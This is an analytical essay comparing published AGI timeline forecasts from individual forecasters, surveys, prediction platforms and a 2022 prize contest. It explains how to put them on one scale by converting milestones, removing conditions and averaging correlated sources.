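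In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The data are consistent with this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI was releasing a backlog of improvements, the average rate since late 2022 is a better guide than the recent one. By Cotra and Denain's lines, that average is about 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate.

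The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI used a small sample of code, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can change the loss even if a model predicts equally well. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Even a real break in the loss may not mean an equally large improvement in what AI can do. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that capability indices such as ECI show no matching break. To explain this mismatch, METR researchers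 hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text before they answer. The loss data show that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but they can't confirm METR's estimate for Anthropic or show that AI caused the improvement.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli accepts that AI is probably automating AI research, but doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027. Many people with long timelines already believed that AI would become good at AI research and then struggle with other kinds of work for lack of data. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them little reason to change their minds. This objection affects the forecast for TED-AI much more than the one for the SAR.

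A shortage of computing power could also slow progress before AI has completely automated AI research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted this analysis too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubled pace rules out the strictest theories, in which extra labour is almost useless without more computing power. But a shortage could still appear later, when AI produces ideas much faster than anyone can test them. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which need more chips. After METR's report, Davidson shortened his timelines considerably but became only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

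Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious mainly because small errors in estimating the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot. He also thinks anyone who changed their mind dramatically in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already told the public how fast they were moving.

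## The numbers longtermists have published about their own views

Most longtermists who publish AGI dates last revised them before METR's November report on Anthropic. Their medians, mainly from spring 2026, range from 2030 to 2045. The forecasters chose different milestones, and for some of them the choice of milestone alone changes the date by several years.

### Cotra and Greenblatt

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines three stages of automation by what would happen to a field if someone removed either the humans or the AI. AI reaches adequacy when it can make some progress, however slowly, with no people at all. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing every human, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed the field up. Early in 2026 she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years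 later, and supremacy within another year. She also applies the stages to AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants that AI depends on.

Cotra warns that when a milestone is only a few years away, changing its definition can double or triple the median wait. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives her medians as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. His own medians were early 2031 and late 2034, though his second milestone also requires AI to match people at winning wars. His two dates are almost four years apart, compared with a one-year difference between his and Cotra's dates for research parity.

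Greenblatt's view changed a lot within a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jumps. He later put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at around 15%, and by spring 2026 he had raised it to a bit below 30%.

He changed his mind mainly because of software tasks where an AI can easily check its own work. He estimated that, when such tasks needed few new ideas, the public models of March 2026 succeeded half the time at work that would take a person between a month and several years. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but they looked about 20 times as long. He also gave AI agents two huge programming projects, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a hard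 AI research problem, they made only about a week's progress because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

Greenblatt also explains why subtracting one median from another is a poor way to estimate the time between milestones. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was in the second half of 2034, about three and a half years after his median for research parity. But if research parity comes before 2035, he expects TED-AI only about 1.75 years later. Each stage might take a very long time, and those slow cases add up, which pushes the later median back. He also thinks TED-AI will follow quickly if parity comes early.

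### Todd, Ord and the slower forecasters

In spring 2026 Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wrote that existing trends would probably bring something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring it in one to two. He gave no probability for the acceleration, so these ranges are not a median estimate. In October he reviewed his March 2025 article, which had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and concluded that he had underestimated the rate of progress.

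Toby Ord's dates are later and much more spread out. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some of their peers see the matter more clearly. The page for a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, still lists his view that transformative AI is likely a decade away.

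Ord's argument is a good reason to give a wide range, but it doesn't determine how wide the range should be, because that depends on whom one counts as a peer and how much weight each peer deserves. A wide range can also include a significant chance that transformative AI arrives soon. Ord's median is 12 years away, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years.

Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work, which Ord cites as 2045, is one of the latest. Erdil evidently thinks AI matters, since he and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy. In 2023 Erdil, Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions had the same long tail and overlapped considerably.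 Since then Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Early 2026 | AI research parity | Early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI research parity | Early 2031 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | AI production parity | Mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 |
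| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Erdil | Cited in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Cotra also gave a rougher forecast in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where she said that AI that could keep itself running without any humans was more likely than not within 10 years. She described this as a pretty late milestone.

### FutureSearch's tracker

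FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how 15 forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools, included people who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals. Two of the 15 are group forecasts, from FutureSearch itself and Metaculus.

FutureSearch chose a definition that most of the forecasts roughly share, in which machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It included everyone whose own definition seemed close enough, which it concedes is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, and didn't convert one milestone into another. It also rounded the date each forecast was made to one of four points, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under late 2025.

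The chart is therefore more useful for following one person over time than for comparing two people. If a forecaster keeps the same definition, its quirks affect both the old and new dates and mostly cancel out. Between 2023 and early 2025, most forecasters, though not Besiroglu, moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

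In January 2025, Amodei made the unusually early prediction that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true and expected it to be clearly false by the middle of 2027.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

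In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who work on existential risk, asked attendees when they expected AGI. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than humans, and told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

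| | 50% chance of AGI | 25% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 59 | 48 |
| Median answer | 2033 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031 to 2036 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Full range | 2027 to 2045 | 2026 to 2040 |

Several respondents said they gave later dates because the question included physical jobs. One said their date would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

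These answers are closer to Ord's than the medians suggest. The typical respondent gave a 25% chance by 2030, and Ord gives about 20% by early 2031. The survey's median is five years earlier than his mainly because its respondents expect AGI soon after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then, whereas Ord spreads the remaining probability over a century.

The wording closely follows the AI Impacts question about full automation of labour, but with "more than 90%" of jobs instead of all jobs. One reader pointed out that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of respondents' 50% dates ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. Leaving out the tenth of jobs that are hardest to automate must explain some of the difference, but the choice of respondents probably explains more.

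Another reader complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, given them essays by its leading figures, and then polled them. He guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that the event had a particular focus, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the essays or saw the full programme. The blogger titotal raised a problem unrelated to the reading list, which is that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

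Respondents whose 50% date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less. Respondents with earlier dates also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25 between the AGI date and the risk).

### The Future Fund puts a price on changing its mind

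In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own AGI probabilities and offered money to anyone who could persuade it to change them. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was on its team. The fund defined AGI as any AI that would transform the world as deeply as cheap AI that could replace human workers in any job.

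| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | Below 10% or above 45% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | Below 30% |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | Below 7% or above 35% |

The fund offered $1.5 million for larger changes, such as moving the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75%. Its figures imply a median of around 2080, assuming that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year between 2043 and 2100 if it hasn't already. Samotsvety's forecast from the same month gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042.

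The fund never awarded the prize. FTX collapsed that November and the fund's team resigned. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, asking again about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe if AGI comes by 2070.

Some entrants argued that AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. They listed the steps in software, hardware and politics that it would require, estimated the chance of each given success at the earlier ones, and multiplied the estimates, which ranged from 16% to 95%. The arithmetic is valid, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, while ten at 90% give 35%. The method also fails if a step isn't necessary. A shortage of chips, for example, might not prevent AGI if researchers find algorithms that need fewer of them.

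One of the two first prizes went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's essay on what interest rates imply about AGI, and the other to an essay about AI risk rather than timelines.

By 2026, opinion had passed the fund's upper threshold, a 45% chance of AGI by 2043. At least three-quarters of the AI safety leaders surveyed that February gave AGI even odds by 2036. Their milestone was easier to reach because it left out up to a tenth of jobs, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the median moved from around 2080 to 2033.

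### Who publishes a number

FutureSearch observes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and that those who do rarely update them, so its tracker favours people who forecast as part of their work. Ord suggests that one reason others stay quiet is that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. A grantmaker with a 2030 median could make sensible decisions for years without publishing that date and exposing herself to such complaints.

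This selection could bias the published dates in either direction. Longtermists who expect AGI to take decades may work on pandemics or nuclear war and have no reason to publish a timeline, which would make the published dates too early to represent the whole community. Employees of AI companies may expect AGI sooner than anyone in the table but be unable to explain why without revealing secrets. The first group is probably larger, though nobody has surveyed both.

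Some people describe how likely AGI is by a given year in words instead of probabilities. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said in July that fully automated AI research would shock him in 2026, was imaginable in 2027 and felt plausible in 2028. He had moved each of these descriptions about a year earlier since January.

### Copying and shared evidence

Many of these forecasters know one another and read each other's drafts. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling in her November analysis, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Lifland and colleagues disclose that Kokotajlo used a private estimate from Greenblatt when choosing the inputs for his August forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reproduced an illustrative AGI curve that Todd had used and said it pretty much represented his own uncertainty, so counting Todd and Patel as two forecasts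 largely counts the same curve twice.

The tracker has a similar problem, since five of its 15 forecasts come from Lifland and four of his collaborators. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* with him and others, and Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch worked with him on the timelines forecast published alongside it.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

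n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 15 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, that is about four. With a correlation of 0.5, it is fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation between these forecasters, but people who share data, models and friends could easily reach 0.5.

A reader of Ord's *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that taking other people's views into account made their own distribution wider and their median later, but also raised their probability of very short timelines. This is a reasonable response to disagreement, but once people have adjusted towards one another, their agreement is no longer good evidence that they are right.

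Forecasters who rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistake without copying anyone. Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines after METR's November report, as did Davidson of Forethought. Mowshowitz says many others have been reconsidering theirs. If METR overestimated the role of AI, the new dates will all be too early for the same reason.

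## Putting the numeric sources on one scale

In February 2026, a group of AI safety leaders gave AGI even odds by 2033. About three months later, LEAP's experts gave 2050. The two groups forecast different milestones, and LEAP's date assumes that AGI comes before 2100. Without that assumption, LEAP's date is about 2057, so the gap between the groups is wider than the published dates suggest.

Four steps make most sources comparable:

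1. Check when the forecasters answered, and compare answers from the same few months.
2. Choose one milestone, and add or subtract time for sources that forecast a different one.
3. Remove any condition, such as "if AGI arrives this century".
4. Draw a curve through the published points and read off the chance by 2030 and by 2040.

Here "by 2030" means by the start of 2030.

An old forecast needs an adjustment for the years that have passed without the milestone. If F(T) was the original chance of arrival by year T, the chance now is

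(F(T) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

In 2023, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027, about 20% by 2030 and about 40% by 2040. HLMI hasn't arrived, so the last two figures fall to 11% and 33%. This adjustment lowers the probability of early dates, whereas people who have answered again since 2023 have mostly moved their estimates earlier. It can't replace a new survey because it accounts only for the time that has passed without HLMI, not for other developments since 2023.

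Milestones take more judgement to put on one scale, partly because a single publication can define the same milestone in two ways. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP's eighth wave compares AI with a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote compares it with "the top human performance", which is a higher standard. Panelists presumably answered the version in the main text.

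### LEAP without its condition

LEAP's three published dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the chance attached to each date by 80% gives the unconditional forecast:

- 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039
- 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050
- 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

The chance reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, about halfway between the last two dates. For the superforecasters, the same step turns a median of 2047 into a 40% chance by 2047.

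Multiplying group medians is only approximate. Suppose three panelists give AGI this century a 50%, 80% and 95% chance, and give it a 50%, 20% and 80% chance of arriving by 2050 if it comes this century. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two numbers gives overall chances of AGI by 2050 of 25%, 16% and 76%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions. They probably come close to that, so the error should be smaller than in this example.

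The chance by 2040 is easy to estimate, at about 22%, because 2040 is next to a published point. The chance by 2030 is a guess, because the institute did not publish that part of the curve. It is 2% if the curve starts slowly and 7% if the chance of arrival is the same every year.

### Metaculus between its published points

80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, or three and seven years away. A lognormal curve is a reasonable way to fill in the rest. It assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which produces the long tail of late dates that most timelines have. The chance of arrival within t years is

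P(t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where m is the median wait, σ is the spread, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The 25% point of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations below the middle, so

σ = ln(7/3) / 0.674 ≈ 1.26

For 2030, t is 4 and the formula gives Φ(−0.45), or 33%. For 2040, t is 14 and it gives Φ(0.55), or 71%.

The curve's 75% point falls in 2042. Metaculus displayed June 2041 for that point in June, when the median and lower quartile had barely moved, so the fit is good. The choice of curve hardly matters for 2030, since a straight line between the two published points gives 31%, compared with the curve's 33%. The meaning of "by 2030" matters more, because counting the whole of 2030 raises the chance from 33% to 39%.

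### From an Automated Coder to AGI

An Automated Coder replaces an AI company's programmers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) replaces its research staff. We can convert a date for either into an AGI date only by adding the time AI would need to learn everyone else's work.

At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which does virtually all cognitive work better than top experts, was about a year after his median for the Automated Coder. For Eli Lifland, the gap was about three years. When Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecasts in April, they moved both milestones about a year and a half earlier, so the gaps hardly changed.

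The table adds a fixed lag to a curve through the three dates that Lifland gave for the Automated Coder in August.

| Lag from Automated Coder to AGI | Median for AGI | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 year | January 2031 | 37% | 74% |
| 3 years | January 2033 | 2% | 71% |
| 10 years | January 2040 | 0% | 50% |

Increasing the lag from one year to three almost eliminates the chance of AGI by 2030 but barely changes the chance by 2040. Two people who accept Lifland's date for the Automated Coder can therefore disagree about whether AGI might arrive this decade.

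A fixed lag is too rigid because nobody knows how long the step will take. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement of its model, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and 60% within three years. Suppose the lag is six months with 30% probability, two years with 30% and six years with 40%. Combining these lags with his August dates gives about a 19% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and 70% by 2040. AGI would come somewhat earlier. The calculation assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when the Automated Coder arrives. In the AI Futures Model, an early arrival tends to go with a short lag, which would raise the 2030 figure, but Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the model was right about this relationship.

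By November the same group expected the remaining steps to take months. Lifland and colleagues forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Someone who accepts their SAR date but thinks AI will need five more years to learn other jobs would put AGI at about 2032.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the 35% to 65% isn't the group's estimate of what will happen. To get that, let s be the chance of a slowdown. Then

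P(by T) = (1 − s) × P(by T without slowdown) + s × P(by T with slowdown)

If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown big enough to rule that out, the overall chance is 40%.

Few slowdowns would be that big. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment work.

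The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of such measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His median estimate is that the six-week training delay would set dangerous capabilities back by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small because research continues during the delay and the later run can use the results. The estimate covers only the training delay, so moving 100 people to other work might add to the setback.

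Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept doing this even after AI had taken over its research, Lifland expects it would delay the SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. The delay is longer for TED-AI because there would be time for more waiting periods.

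Lifland stresses that these are medians of wide distributions. They also come from the AI Futures Model, which did not predict the acceleration METR reported in November. But even if the training delay were ten times as long as he estimates, it would move a 2027 forecast by less than a month.

An international agreement could have a far larger effect. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Because this is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the same people can consistently expect an SAR in 2027 if nobody intervenes and hope that superintelligence is delayed until 2040. A reader converting their forecasts can ignore the measures Anthropic has announced and concentrate on how likely governments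 are to impose a long slowdown.

### The sources side by side

The table lists the main sources in the order forecasters answered. Figures marked ≈ are converted, and the rest are as published. Forecasts for HLMI are still conditional on no major disruption to science, and those in both AI Futures rows are still conditional on no deliberate slowdown, because removing those conditions would require probabilities that the forecasters didn't give.

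| Source | Date asked | Milestone | Median | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Four-part test of general AI | 2060 | Under 5% | ≈13% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test with expert help | 2041 | 31% | ≈50% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | ≈20% | ≈40% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Under 10% | ≈12% |
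| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90% of jobs, including physical ones | 2033 | 25% | ≈80% |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | General AI, including a robot task | 2033 | ≈33% | ≈71% |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | ≈16% | ≈54% |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | At least 90% of tasks in every desk job | ≈2057 | ≈2% to 7% | ≈22% |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder plus 1 to 3 years | ≈2031 to 2033 | ≈2% to 37% | ≈71% to 74% |
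| Metaculus | November 2026 | General AI, including a robot task | April 2030 | ≈47% | ≈85% |
| AI Futures Project forecasters | November 2026 | TED-AI | – | At least 35% to 65% | – |

Metaculus' November reading has only a median, so the spread shown for it comes from the reading taken between July and October. The last row is a minimum because the forecasters gave probabilities of 35% to 65% for before 2028, two years earlier than the column's cutoff.

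The converted figures are accurate to within perhaps five percentage points where the year lies between two published dates, and less accurate elsewhere. They also have all the weaknesses of the original figures. For example, the 2040 figure for HLMI averages the results of two versions of a question, which produced medians 17 years apart.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Comparing sources that differ in only one respect helps to separate the causes. The AI Impacts survey offers the best comparison of definitions, because similar samples of researchers answered questions about two milestones in the same month. They gave HLMI about a 40% chance by 2040 and full automation of labour about 12%. The order and wording of the questions caused some of that gap, so the effect of the milestone itself is smaller. On Metaculus, the medians for weakly general AI and general AI were three years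 apart in the same reading. Ryan Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and TED-AI were about three and a half years apart. So for people who expect AGI soon, changing the milestone usually moves the date by a few years.

Sarma and colleagues argue that prediction platforms look more optimistic than surveys because of how they define AGI. A platform needs criteria that someone can verify, which narrows the target, and AI will presumably reach a narrower target sooner. This is plausible for the examinations and coding tests in the main Metaculus question, but the robot task in the same question makes the forecast date later.

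When the question was asked has had effects of a similar size. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for HLMI became 13 years earlier. Between February and November 2026, the Metaculus median became three years earlier and the chance of AGI by 2030 rose from about 33% to 47%, with no change to the question. Part of any gap between a LEAP figure from May and a Metaculus figure from November therefore comes from six months of news.

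Forecasters with different backgrounds give different estimates even when the question and the date are the same. In a survey described by METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms, so the question is about fast AI progress in general.

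Among forecasts made in the first half of 2026, the widest gap is between the AI safety leaders, at about 80% by 2040, and LEAP's experts, at about 22%. The two groups answered within three months of each other, so timing explains little of the gap. Definitions don't explain much either. LEAP's milestone covers every desk job, while the safety leaders could leave out up to a tenth of jobs but had to include physical ones, and several said that including physical jobs had made their dates later. LEAP's experts also predicted when their panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives. If agreement takes three years, their chance of AGI itself by 2040 equals their chance of agreement by 2043, which is about 28% and would narrow the 58-point gap by 6 points.

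Most of the remaining gap comes from who answered and what they believe about AI, and the two are hard to separate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety, and those who do spend more time with the evidence. Discussion doesn't reliably settle such differences. Sarma and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

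The August forecasts from the AI Futures Project come closest to isolating a disagreement about the world. Lifland and colleagues worked together, used the same model, and forecast the same milestone on the same day under the same condition, yet their 90% dates for the Automated Coder were forty years apart. Better definitions won't remove that gap, because it comes from different beliefs about what happens if current trends falter.

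Sarma and colleagues group the underlying disputes into three: whether present methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI will improve once it contributes to research, and how quickly the economy will change in response. The last one matters for a forecast of transformative AI but should hardly affect a forecast of TED-AI. Using TED-AI as the common milestone can therefore remove that dispute from the comparison, but the other two would remain.

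### Averaging sources that share evidence

For anyone combining the table's forecasts into one, averaging the probabilities for each year is better than averaging the medians. The safety leaders' median is 2033 and LEAP's is 2057, which gives a midpoint of 2045. But averaging the two groups' probabilities with equal weights gives a 51% chance by 2040, so the median of the combined forecast is about 2040. The midpoint is later because it doesn't account for how much probability the safety leaders place on the next few years.

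Pooling forecasts of different milestones also causes errors. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited an aggregation of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. The main Metaculus question stood at 2033 in both October 2025 and February 2026. Someone who quoted 2030 as the view of forecasting platforms would have given a date three years earlier than the largest group of forecasters did on the standard question.

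Even with a single milestone, averaging only removes errors that differ from one source to the next. Suppose each source's date is off by a shared error with a standard deviation of four years, and by its own separate error with a standard deviation of three. One source is then typically wrong by

√(4² + 3²) = 5 years

and the average of n sources by

√(4² + 3²/n) years

The average of ten sources has a typical error of 4.1 years. If the sources' errors were independent, it would be 1.6 years. The average is only slightly more reliable than any single source, though it looks much better.

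The sources use different methods but share a lot of evidence, because the people behind them watched the same models come out. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless describe surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent methods, so they take the move towards earlier dates in all of them as a stronger signal. The dates given by individual forecasters in FutureSearch's tracker also moved together, mostly later during 2025 and then earlier in the first months of 2026. Almost every group whose forecasts Todd checked in October had underestimated progress, so an average of those groups would also have underestimated it.

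The last two rows of the table overlap because the AI Futures Project's November forecast relies heavily on METR's report on Anthropic, and Metaculus participants consider that forecast important. Treating the two rows as independent evidence for a short timeline therefore counts much of METR's report twice.

An average also depends on which sources the compiler includes. Averaging the most recent 2026 figures from the safety leaders, Metaculus, Ord and LEAP's experts gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Adding four AI safety researchers who each say 80% would raise the average to 70%, even though their answers may add no information beyond the survey of safety leaders. Adding a panel of economists would probably lower it.

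It is more informative to group the sources by the evidence they rely on, choose one from each group, and state the weights. A reader who gives LEAP's experts three-quarters of the weight and the safety leaders one-quarter gets about 10% by 2030 and 37% by 2040. Reversing the weights gives about 20% and 66%. Anyone who disagrees with either result can then argue about how much to trust each group, which accounts for most of the difference.

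## Short timelines stated without numbers

Many people who expect AGI soon never publish a probability that can be compared with LEAP's or Metaculus'. Some use the word "may", which is consistent with either a 5% or a 95% chance. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years". According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

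A reader can estimate a number from such a statement by asking the speaker, translating the words, working out limits from the speaker's other beliefs, offering a bet, or looking at what the speaker does. Even together, these five methods usually leave a range tens of percentage points wide. That can still be useful, because LEAP's experts and the AI safety leaders differ by 58 points on the probability of AGI by 2040.

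### Asking for a milestone and two dates

If the person is willing to talk, a reader can ask her which milestone she means, whether she assumes that nobody slows AI down, and by what dates she thinks there is a 25% and a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

A median alone doesn't determine a forecaster's probabilities for other years, so a second date matters. Suppose she gives only a median, the end of 2031, five years away. With a lognormal curve like the one fitted to Metaculus' forecast, her chance of AGI by 2030 could be 15% if she is fairly sure of the date (σ = 0.5) or 40% if she is very unsure (σ = 2). If she also gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, σ is about 1.36, and the curve gives 35% by 2030 and 76% by 2040.

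Someone who says timelines are short may give different numbers depending on how she is asked. AI Impacts got medians 17 years apart by asking for years in one version of its question and probabilities in the other, so it helps to ask both ways and let her reconcile the answers. The larger problem is that most statements about short timelines come from people the reader can't question.

### What "probably" means to different readers

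In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent helped write an intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When an official asked what that meant, Kent said about 65%, which alarmed the official because he had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

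Kent later proposed fixed meanings, such as 63% to 87% for "probable". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a similar scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. But when the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports, many interpreted the words as probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even with the scale in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. In an older experiment, 23 NATO officers disagreed widely about what most such phrases meant but largely agreed about "better than even", which comes close to stating a number.

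The meaning of a probability word also depends on the event it describes. In experiments with weather forecasts, people attached a higher probability to "likely" snow in December than to "likely" snow in October. A "high risk" of a plane crash might be one in a thousand. So a scale built for ordinary events can't be applied directly to AGI, let alone to a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz's forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) shows that even a partial number makes a forecast easier to interpret. His probability for 2027 is "not so far under" 50%, which might mean 35% to 49%. Having nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 would be "surprising to me but not shocking", which might mean a 10% to 30% chance. On those readings, he gives an SAR roughly a 70% to 90% chance by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. The ranges are guesses, but even if they were twice as wide, it would still be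 clear that he expects an SAR within about two years.

Some forecasts contain no probability word. The last of nine predictions in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is just "AGI 2027", with no definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote just as flatly in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027.

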